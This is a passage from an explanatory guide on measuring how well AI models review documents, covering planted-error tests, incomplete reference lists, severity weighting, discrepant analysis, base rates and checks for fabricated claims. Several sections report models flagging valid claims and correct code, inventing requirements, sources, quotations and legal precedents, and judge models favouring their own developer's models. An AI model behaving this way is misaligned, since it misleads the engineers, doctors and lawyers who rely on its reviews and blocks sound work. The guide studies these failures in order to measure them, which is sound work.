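Newer models do much better on other planted-error tests. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, and reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them from a single prompt. It found 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system that gives the model one passage at a time with a running summary of the paper. GPT-5.5 also caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors that month. The models have surely improved since GPT-5, but neither test filtered its errors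 as strictly as FLAWS did, so part of the rise from 39% to about 71% may come from easier errors.

Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models scored close to the maximum. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A firm that worries about missing alarm tests should therefore plant omissions as well as wrong numbers.

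The overall hit rate depends as much on the mix of errors as on their difficulty. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. A different mix would change its overall rate of 71.6%. As Litvak points out, nobody knows the mix of errors in real papers, so nobody can adjust the average to match it.

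Some planted errors are not actually errors, and a perfect reviewer would lose marks for not flagging them. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. They also acknowledge that models may find model-written errors easier to spot.

A good remedy is to put real mistakes back into documents. Briand and colleagues used documents with defects that people had made during writing or had discovered later in development. An engineering firm could do the same with its archive by restoring the original fault to a corrected risk assessment. The fault would be natural and the firm would know where it was, but this method can only use faults that someone has already found.

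#### How much the reviewer may say

Longer reports raise the hit rate on planted errors too. On FLAWS, GPT-5 found 9.0% of the errors with its top guess, 19.2% with its top three and 39.1% with all ten. In the psychology papers, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments, about 51 per paper, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 with 125. Neither test penalises wrong or trivial comments. Testers should publish the number of findings per case beside every hit rate. If their staff would read only the first ten, they should cap the number of findings before the trial.

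#### How incomplete a pool can be

Researchers can also use planted errors to measure how much a pool leaves out. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100 errors. If he had built his list by pooling their findings, GPT-5.5 would have scored 76% (71/93) instead of 71%. The six models in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted, so pooling their findings would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 71.6% to about 86%. Hit rates measured against a pool of only models' findings can therefore be considerably too high, even when the models come from different companies.

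### Why few cases are fully covered

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a test built from 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, that their authors had later corrected. The team started from those corrections to compile a list of 717 issues in the earlier versions. Typos were excluded, and each issue had to be a mathematical defect, such as a proof step that doesn't follow or a claim that goes beyond what the paper proves.

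Each of 11 models read each paper's source file once and reported the location, type and severity of every issue it found. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then matched the reports to the list.

| Model | Issues found (of 717) | Papers with every issue found | Papers with every issue found and correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 46.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
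| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has a large lead, but it reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, and the scoring did not penalise extra reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the other three models in the table ran at their maximum.

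GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, but it found every issue in fewer than half of the papers. Basic probability explains most of this gap. If a model has an independent 77.4% chance of finding each issue, its chance of finding all the issues in a paper falls quickly as their number grows.

| Issues in the paper | Chance of finding all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 8% |

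The papers averaged 3.6 listed issues. The drop to 12% comes from a stricter rule that also required the model to give the exact severity and type of every issue, and to name the right theorem or lemma where there was one. GPT-6 Astra met that standard for 42.0% of the issues. At that rate, a paper with three issues would have about a 7% chance of a perfect review (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42), and papers with a single issue raise the average.

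The number of fully covered cases also depends on where the misses fall. Suppose 15 of the invented firm's 25 assessments had two logged issues each and 10 had three, for a total of 60. The model's 21 misses would give it a hit rate of 65% wherever they fell. But it would have covered 18 assessments completely if the misses all fell in seven of the three-issue assessments, and only four if each fell in a different assessment.

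The 65% is a fair summary if the model gives a second opinion, because each extra issue it finds is useful. But if the firm wants to stop having an engineer read the assessments, it needs to know in how many of them the model found every issue, because a single missed fault may cause an accident.

Of the 717 issues, 72 were missed by all 11 models. Of these, 57 were minor, 14 moderate and one serious. Overclaims in the prose were especially hard to find, and 21 of the 131 were missed by every model. Had the K2 Team pooled the models' findings instead of starting from the authors' corrections, its list would have left out those 72 issues and GPT-6 Astra would have scored 86% (555/645). The team's list is also incomplete, because authors correct only the mistakes they learn about.

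### Weighting misses by severity

The K2 Team graded severity by the repair each issue needed. A minor issue needed a short local fix, while a serious one needed an essentially new proof or a major retreat from the result, or could not be repaired at all. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues (95.7%), compared with 77.4% of all issues, so most of the issues it missed were less serious. GLM-5.3 found slightly fewer issues overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but more of the serious ones (42, compared with 39 and 38). With so few serious issues, the order may be due to chance.

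Some testers combine the grades into one weighted hit rate. Suppose the 60 logged issues in the invented trial consist of 6 severe, 18 moderate and 36 mild ones, and a severe issue counts for 24 points, a moderate one for 8 and a mild one for 1. The maximum is 324 points. The model's 39 hits could then give very different scores:

| Issues found | Plain hit rate | Weighted 1:8:24 | Weighted 1:2:3 |
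|---|---|---|---|
| 2 severe, 10 moderate, 27 mild | 65% | 48% | 59% |
| 6 severe, 14 moderate, 19 mild | 65% | 85% | 72% |

Weighting shows a difference that the plain rate does not, but the size of that difference depends heavily on the weights. In the first row, the model missed four of the six severe faults, which an engineer would want to know whatever the weights were.

#### NOHARM

The 1:8:24 weights come from NOHARM, a medical benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) describe in *First, do NOHARM*. The benchmark tests a model's advice on what to do for a patient, so a miss is an appropriate action the model did not recommend.

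The 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on real questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care sent electronically to specialists. To build the list of possible actions, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. They merged the 17,278 answers into 4,249 options, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug.

Three physicians independently rated every option on a nine-point scale, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A score of 7 to 9 meant a doctor should take the action, and a score of 1 to 3 meant a doctor should not. Scores farther from the midpoint indicated more severe possible harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

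The options on the list came from eight models, so an important action may be missing if none of them generated it. The researchers chose the weights from a range of possibilities because these gave a stable ranking of the models, so the weights don't measure harm directly.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that only checked whether the advice given was correct would have missed most of them.

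Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate of 24.6% is about two-thirds of this baseline, and the best system's 2.9% is less than a tenth of it. In the other 63% of cases, no single omission counted as severe, so a model that gave no advice would have looked safe. An engineering firm could work out the same baseline by counting the assessments with at least one severe fault, since a reviewer who reports nothing would miss them all.

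The benchmark also includes 1,000 reworded cases. For each original, specialists picked ten changes that altered the presentation but not the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on these variants, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. A hit rate measured on one version of each file may therefore be too high.

Some omissions are less alarming than they sound. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a short reply. General models scored better when the prompt asked for complete advice, so some of their misses came from their instructions. The grader seems reliable, since it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against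 0.78).

#### The study of 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study of whether a model helps doctors avoid such errors. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The researchers scored all 606 plans against the same list, using the severity weights.

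The physicians did better with access to AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did as they used it. The physicians and the model missed different things, but using the model helped the physicians catch only some of their omissions.

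## Judging the findings that no reviewer raised

A model finding that is missing from the reviewers' log is either a mistake by the model or an issue the reviewers overlooked. The invented model's precision rose from 39% to 69% after adjudicators checked its 61 unmatched findings, because some of them were real issues.

Some studies label every finding that no reviewer raised an error. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers with human reviews and sorted the results into hits, misses and "false alarms". The human reviews were the only standard, so a "false alarm" is any AI comment that no human reviewer made, even if it was correct.

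In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) asked ChatGPT, running the now old GPT-4 Turbo, to review 179 code changes. Human reviewers had made 447 useful comments on these changes. ChatGPT made the same recommendation as only 45 of those comments (10%), or 103 (23%) including partial matches. It also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 292 of these.

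| Judgement | Comments | Share of those judged |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Generic, such as asking the developer to double-check the change | 86 | 32% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Raters could not tell | 23 | – |

One of the meaningful comments pointed out a real bug that the human reviewers had missed. The new code was supposed to shorten two lists if they were too long, but it saved the shortened second list over the first. A comment in the "not meaningful" group warned about duplicate log messages, but the two messages could never both appear.

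ChatGPT made 1,290 comments. If every unmatched comment were an error, only 8% of the total would have been worth making. If the sample is typical, the true figure is between 44% and 51%, depending on how the 23 comments that the raters couldn't judge are counted. Developers would still have to read about as many useless comments as useful ones.

### Adjudicating without knowing the source

The raters in that study knew that ChatGPT had written every comment. Raters who know this may judge a model's findings more harshly than a colleague's if they distrust the model, or too generously if they hope to deploy it. A firm can reduce this problem by giving its adjudicators the model's and the engineers' findings in a single list, in one format and in random order, without naming the source.

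In the invented trial, the list would have 121 entries: 39 issues that both the model and the engineers raised, 61 findings from the model alone and 21 from the engineers alone. For the 39 shared issues, the firm could pick one of the two wordings at random. Including the engineers' findings also lets the firm compare the model's precision with theirs. A precision of 69% looks much better if the adjudicators accept 75% of the engineers' findings than if they accept 98%.

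At least two experts should rate each finding independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. It's worth trying the categories on a small batch first. Crupi and his co-authors began with only "meaningful" and "not meaningful", and the two raters disagreed on 9 of the first 30 comments. Many comments were neither wrong nor useful, so the researchers added the generic categories and an option for comments they couldn't judge. In the end the raters disagreed on about 20% of the sample and needed the third researcher for 16 comments.

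The adjudicators also need a category for findings that are real but trivial. Of the 316 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker reported in published AI papers, 263 were genuine, but the human raters considered only 86 of those potentially substantive. A potentially substantive mistake might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. The checker's precision was therefore 83% for mistakes of any kind and 27% for potentially substantive ones. An author fixing a draft may want all 263, while an editor deciding whether to investigate a published paper would mostly care about the 86.

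The 83% has other limits. Bianchi and colleagues divided the papers among themselves and judged the output of their own checker, with no human findings mixed in. They looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, so there was less room for bias than in rating code style. They also drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, so its precision could differ on other papers.

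The checker found 60% of planted errors, averaged over three runs on altered copies of papers that team members had co-written. The rate ranged from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for errors in mathematics.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a blind test. It describes a system that checks a paper's claims against the literature and the paper's own derivations, and sometimes runs its code. The researchers compared this system with OpenAI's Codex, both running on GPT-5.5. For 36 papers, they put both systems' findings into a common format, removed the names and shuffled the order. Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience rated the findings.

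Three students judged each finding that was absent from the human reviews, in two steps. They first compared the finding with the paper, then saw the system's evidence and decided whether that evidence was valid and justified the conclusion. A finding had to pass both steps, and one that a student couldn't resolve counted as rejected. The students accepted 84.6% of FactReview's extra findings and 72.9% of Codex's.

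These percentages count individual judgements, so if two of the three students had accepted each finding, the acceptance rate would be 67%, even though a majority had accepted every one. The design makes the comparison between the two systems fairly convincing, but it can't show how the students would have rated human findings presented in the same way. Students may also accept a plausible finding that a specialist would reject.

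The two-step judgement is worth copying because it separates a real issue from the reason given for it, which may rest on invented facts.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements favours the model

A firm with little time might ask its adjudicators to check only the cases where the model and the human reviewers disagreed. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They give every patient a new test and an older, imperfect one, then use a better test to settle the disagreements. They calculate the new test's accuracy from the corrected results.

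The FDA advises against this because doing so assumes that both tests are right whenever they agree. The 2003 draft of the same guidance gives an example with 220 patients.

| New test | Old test | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

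The tests agree on 211 of the 220 patients (95.9%). A perfect third test of the other nine would show that the new test was right about eight of them. If the researchers then corrected the old test's results, the apparent agreement would rise to 219 of 220 (99.5%). But both tests are wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agree, six of whom have the disease, and nobody rechecks those seven. The corrected table would give the new test a hit rate of 97.8% (45/46), although it found only 44 of the 51 patients with the disease (86.3%).

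Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the apparent agreement but can't lower it, because the agreements are never rechecked. Even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it, according to the FDA's draft. With nine disagreements, coin tosses would settle four or five in the new test's favour on average, raising agreement to about 98%. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias usually favours the new test.

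The engineering firm could easily make this mistake with its verdicts. Suppose a senior engineer rechecked only the five assessments on which the model and the reviewers disagreed, and sided with the model on three. Agreement would rise from 80% to 92%, but she would not have rechecked the 12 that both the model and the reviewers passed. A fault in one of those would be the most dangerous, because nobody would be looking for it.

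The 69% precision has a milder version of the problem. The adjudicators checked the 61 unmatched findings, but the firm assumed the 39 matched ones were real because an engineer had logged them too. If the engineers and the model had both relied on an outdated standard for 4 of the 39, the true precision would be 65%.

The FDA recommends rechecking at least some of the agreements too, against a true reference standard, to get unbiased estimates. A random sample is enough if the testers weight it properly. For example, the adjudicators could check 13 of the 39 matched findings and let each one stand for three. If one of the 13 was mistaken, the firm would estimate that 3 of the 39 were, for a precision of 66%. The FDA warns in its draft that the sample may have to be so large that it would be simpler to recheck everything. Rechecking everything is simpler here, because there are only 39 findings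 and 20 assessments. Either way, the firm should publish the original table alongside the adjudicated results.

### Why the trial needs sound cases

A model that criticises everything will catch every faulty case, so a trial that contains only faulty cases won't reveal this behaviour. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, single claims with supporting statistics, some valid and some impossible, and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones.

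A criticism of a valid claim isn't necessarily wrong, because a reviewer can nearly always ask for more detail. But a reader couldn't tell whether a claim was valid from the fact that one of these models had criticised it. Pradhan and Goley therefore used a judge model to count how often each model named the specific flaw in an impossible claim. The models named the flaw in 95% to 100% of reviews when it was an impossibly narrow confidence interval, but in only 0% to 23% when it was a p-value too small for the test that supposedly produced it. Counting any criticism as a hit would have given all six models 100% on both.

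More forceful instructions may not help. In a related experiment, the models had to weigh conflicting sources, and the prompt listed the exact statistical checks to make. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave less weight to the impossible statistics, but also somewhat less to the valid ones, though that drop was smaller.

#### Correct and faulty versions of the same design

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) measures both kinds of error on the same designs. It uses 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe the circuits on a chip. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but simulations confirmed that one was correct and the other had a bug. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. Each of 12 reviewing models saw one module at a time and had to decide, without running it, whether it met the specification.

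Together the models missed 59 bugs (4%) and rejected 325 correct modules (24%). These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both modules judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

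If Mahmud had tested only the buggy modules, GPT-4.1 would have ranked above Claude Haiku 5.5, even though GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5's results suggest that a good model can avoid both missing bugs and rejecting correct code on short modules like these, the longest of which had 134 lines.

When models rejected correct modules, they often misapplied a rule of the language or invented a requirement that the specification didn't contain. An engineering firm should expect similar mistakes, such as a finding that a design needs a second relief valve when no standard requires one.

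Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic step by step before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. In a follow-up with three models, asking for the same reasoning after the verdict didn't help. Neither did taking a majority vote over five runs, because the models usually gave the same verdict all five times.

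Mahmud also had to correct the reference standard. In six of the original 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy module was logically sound and had failed its test because of a quirk of the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses, so the models were right in half of those cases.

The firm could build similar pairs from its archive by matching an assessment that reviewers sent back with the corrected version they later approved. It would need to check that the approved version was sound and remove any sign of which version came first.

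#### Checking the stated reason

A model that rejects most designs will correctly reject many faulty ones by luck. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the models had correctly flagged. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the specification, both modules and the simulation results, but not the name of the reviewing model. They classified each explanation as identifying the real defect, describing a false one or being too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements.

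Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they attributed the fault to legal code and never mentioned the reset.

The 94% may be slightly too high. A person checked the 50 explanations the judges had labelled false and confirmed that 48 were false, but nobody similarly checked the explanations the judges had accepted. This resembles discrepant analysis, because the human check could only raise the score. Both judges also rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case, even though the models' names were hidden. Hiding names therefore does not make a judge model impartial, so a firm should use judges from different developers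 or, in a small trial, human experts.

### Precision when faults are rare

With its hit rate and specificity both at 80%, the invented model's precision fell from 73% at a base rate of 40% to 31% at 10%. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are faulty and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are sound and flagged.

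If only 5% of the firm's everyday assessments were faulty, then out of every 100 assessments the model would flag 4 of the 5 faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Its precision would be 17%, because only 4 of its 23 flags would be correct.

The next table shows the precision for a hit rate of 80% and three levels of specificity.

| Base rate | Specificity 80% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
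|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 45% |

When faults are rare, raising the specificity improves precision much more than raising the hit rate does. At a base rate of 5%, a model with a perfect hit rate and a specificity of 80% would have a precision of only 21%, while a model with a hit rate of 80% and a specificity of 95% would have a precision of 46%.

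Half of the modules in Mahmud's test were buggy. Of the modules that Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected, 98% were buggy, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4. If only 5% of modules were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, these figures would fall to about 74% and 15%. The two models missed the same number of bugs, but at that 5% rate, engineers using GPT-5.4 would have to check almost seven rejected modules to find each buggy one, and might soon stop reading its warnings.

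The firm should therefore estimate its everyday base rate from past records and use the formula, instead of quoting the 73% from the trial. The result is still approximate, because the sound assessments in the trial may be harder or easier than the usual ones. A precision of 17% may also be acceptable. If an engineer needs ten minutes to recheck a flagged assessment, the firm would spend just under four hours to find four faulty assessments in every hundred. That would be worthwhile if one of the faults could lead to an explosion, but not if they were mostly missing signatures.

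## Detecting fabricated claims

In the hypothetical trial, 7 of the model's 31 false alarms rested on fabricated facts. Detecting these requires someone to check the model's claims against the records, for example by looking for a 2021 inspection report it cited. Much of this work is clerical, so software can do a good part of it once the firm decides which errors count as fabrications.

### What counts as a fabrication

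People use the word "hallucination" for several different errors. The 31 false alarms might break down like this:

| Kind of error | What the model wrote | What the firm found | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A 2021 inspection report recorded corrosion on the relief valve. | There is no such report. | 2 |
| Invented or altered quotation | "The alarm has not been tested." | The sentence in the file is "The alarm has now been tested." | 1 |
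| False statement about the case file | The assessment contains no emergency plan. | The plan is on page 31. | 3 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The manufacturer's data sheet requires a new valve every year. | The data sheet requires a yearly inspection. | 1 |
| Mistaken judgement on true facts | The last valve service was three years ago, so the vessel is unsafe. | The date is right, but three years is a normal gap for this valve. | 24 |

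A mistaken judgement isn't a fabrication, because the facts behind it are true and an engineer can dispute the conclusion. The other four errors give the reader a false idea of what the file or a source contains. The data-sheet error is the mildest, and some researchers would call it an unsupported claim instead of a fabrication. But it may be the one an engineer is most likely to miss, because they might check only that the data sheet exists.

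Published hallucination rates often mix these errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* counted 42 hallucinations in a model's comments on 213 prescriptions. Sixteen were drug interactions not listed in the package insert, which are clearly fabrications. Another 19 were wrong dosing advice, which could be misreported facts or bad judgements. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

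### Checking the output step by step

The firm can check a model's review in five steps:

1. Split the output into single factual claims.
2. Search the file for every quotation.
3. Look up every cited source.
4. Test whether the cited passage supports the claim.
5. Send whatever remains to a person.

#### Splitting the output

The sentence "The 2021 inspection report shows that the valve was corroded and overdue for service" contains three claims: that the report exists, that it records corrosion, and that it records an overdue service. A checker that treated the sentence as one claim might confirm only the corrosion and approve the whole sentence.

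Splitting a review into claims can also introduce errors. *LegalHalluLens*, a June 2026 study of contract review by Yadav and Gurugubelli, gives the example of a supplier who must compensate a buyer for certain legal claims, except as another section provides. If the splitter drops the exception, a true statement becomes false. Each claim therefore needs to keep its conditions and name its subject. Testers should also compare a few lists of claims with the original reviews, because nobody will check a claim that the splitter left out.

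#### Searching for quotations

A text search is an easy and reliable way to catch quotations that the model made up, as long as the software ignores differences in spacing, hyphens and line breaks.

Scanning software misreads some letters, so an exact search of a scanned document will reject some genuine quotations. A looser search will accept them but can also accept altered ones. For example, "The alarm has not been tested" differs from "The alarm has now been tested" by one character out of 29, so a search that accepts anything at least 95% similar would treat them as a match. A person should check every near match.

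The search also passes a genuine quotation about the wrong vessel. The search is more useful if the firm tells the model to attach a quotation and page number to each statement about the file. This won't help with a statement that something is missing, such as the emergency plan, because there is nothing to quote.

#### Looking up sources

The next step is to look for each cited report, standard or court decision in an archive or official register. This catches invented sources, but a source that doesn't turn up should first be labelled "not found" rather than "fabricated", because it may have a different number or be in another department's archive.

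In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, published in April 2026, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada had three models answer 21 essay questions, each with three different prompts. The models were Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), GPT-4o (November 2024) and o3 (April 2025), all far behind the best models of late 2026. A law school graduate then checked every law and precedent that the 189 answers mentioned.

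| Type of source | Mentions | Hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |
| Both | 3,016 | 676 | 22.4% |

The overall rate was 22.4%, but two-thirds of the precedents were wrong. Newer models, especially ones with access to a legal database, may do much better, so these percentages are out of date as a guide to what a law firm should expect. The gap is still a good reason to report obscure sources separately from well-known ones. An engineering firm might find that its model cites national standards correctly but invents inspection reports.

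The graduate checked only whether each precedent cited in an answer matched a real one and, if the answer quoted it, checked the quotation. A real precedent that had nothing to do with the argument could therefore pass if the model didn't quote from it. Only one person did the labelling, so there is no measure of how often a second would have disagreed.

#### Testing whether the source supports the claim

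Next, a person or a judge model reads each claim beside the passage it cites and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This step catches the data-sheet error, which a search of the archive would miss.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint that Bodanki and colleagues posted on medRxiv in August, which includes a measurement of how well software can detect hallucinations. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, in a system of seven hospitals. The tool had produced 706 summaries, too many for physicians to check by hand, so the researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into small factual units and looked for hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on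 96.95% of 295 units. In the other 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

The "twelve percent" in the headline is therefore the share of units that the detector flagged, and physicians had not confirmed most of them. An agreement rate of 96.95% means the detector and the physicians disagreed on 9 units. That is good but less impressive than it looks, because a detector that never flagged anything would agree with physicians about 88% of the time if 12% of units were hallucinations. If the detector were wrong on 3% of all units, always in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. Five summaries are also a very small sample, since the detector may be much less accurate on some patients' records than on others. The firm would want the detector's hit rate and specificity separately, as with any judge model.

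Checkers seem to be better at catching fabricated items than at catching errors in real ones. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several agents, all running the model Gemma 4 26B, debate the clauses that the same model had extracted from 120 contracts. The debate reduced the number of extracted clauses that were not in the contracts from 524 to 287. The number of real clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the agent challenging the extractions shared the mistaken assumptions of the model that made them. A firm should probably use a different developer's model to check the extractions.

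#### Sending the rest to a person

A person should review claims the checker couldn't decide, near matches, claims without a source, and claims that something is missing. In the invented trial, the wrong statement about the emergency plan would probably go to a reviewer, because someone has to read the whole file to be sure the plan isn't in it.

The person should also check a random sample of the claims the checker passed. Otherwise the firm won't learn what the checker missed, which is also the problem with rechecking only disagreements.

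People also disagree on some of these labels, but their agreement can be high. In the prescription study, two human raters deciding which comments were hallucinations reached a kappa of 0.86 on the model's ordinary output and 0.81 on its output after the researchers supplied it with drug information.

A review can pass all five steps and still miss important issues. The hospital tool used, on average, 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. A summary based on so few notes could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the main diagnosis, so the firm still needs to count missed issues separately.

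### Choosing the denominator

To turn the count of fabrications into a rate, the firm has to choose a denominator. Suppose the seven fabrications occur in five of the 25 assessments and, as before, each finding rests on four statements of fact.

| Rate | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of statements | 7 of 400 | How often a single statement is a fabrication |
| 7% of findings | 7 of 100 | How often a finding rests on one |
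| 23% of false alarms | 7 of 31 | How much of the model's error is fabrication |
| 20% of assessments | 5 of 25 | How often an engineer will meet at least one in a review |

The 2% and the 20% come from the same seven errors. If the firm plans to send whole reviews to clients, the 20% is the figure to worry about. The 23% can be misleading when a firm compares models, because a model could lower it by making more mistakes of other kinds. (Zero fabrications in so small a trial would not show that the true rate was zero.)

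In the prescription study, the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per comment or per prescription. The model made 101 comments, of which 42 (42%) were hallucinations. These affected 19.7% of the 213 prescriptions. The rate per comment matters more to a pharmacist deciding whether to trust a warning, and the rate per prescription matters more to a manager estimating how many prescriptions would get a false warning. After the researchers gave the model information from the package inserts, 10 of its 94 comments were hallucinations, affecting 4.7% of prescriptions.

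Even when few sentences contain a hallucination, many documents can also contain at least one. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If these were spread evenly, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, so the note would have about an 18% chance of containing a significant one. The hospital tool's summaries had about 60 units each, so a rate of 11.79% means about seven flagged units per summary.

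For the Japanese bar exam, rates per mention and per answer give different impressions of the same models. Each model wrote 63 answers.

| Model | Laws and precedents mentioned | Share that were hallucinations | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,807 | 29.8% | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 801 | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 408 | 11.0% | 0.7 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o appear equally reliable per citation, but an answer by Claude 3 Opus would contain twice as many false citations because it cited more. Although GPT-4o's answers had fewer false citations, law professors gave them the lowest average marks of the three.

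#### A denominator that reordered the models

The contract study by Yadav and Gurugubelli shows that the choice can even change which model looks best. Four models searched 510 commercial contracts for 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability. Lawyers had already marked which clauses each contract contained. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided whether the content each model reported was right.

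| Model | Wrong content, among real clauses found | Wrong, among all clauses reported | Absent clauses reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 65.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 62.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 63.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 63.7% | 7.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest rate in the first column of results and the highest in the second. The first column excludes clauses that a model reported but the contract didn't contain, and Gemini 3 Flash reported the most of these. It also missed the fewest real clauses and got 46.9% of the clauses actually in the contracts right, more than any other model. A lawyer who would rather delete a false clause than miss a real one might still choose it.

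These rates are high partly because the judge was strict. It counted an answer as wrong if the model left out an exception, which is an omission, not a fabrication. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B had nearly the same rate of wrong content, but 21.0% of GPT-5.2's errors were conditions it had added, against about 3.5% of Qwen's. Far more of Qwen's errors were missing conditions. By this count, GPT-5.2 added a condition to about 11% of the real clauses it found and Qwen to about 2%. That difference is large, but smaller differences between the models may mean nothing because nobody compared the judge's labels with those of human experts.

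The error rate depended more on the kind of clause than on the model. Between 65% and 74% of the answers about amounts and obligations were wrong, compared with 29% to 35% of those about dates and deadlines. An average across all clauses would therefore overstate the error rate for a firm that mainly wanted renewal dates from its contracts.

#### AA-Omniscience

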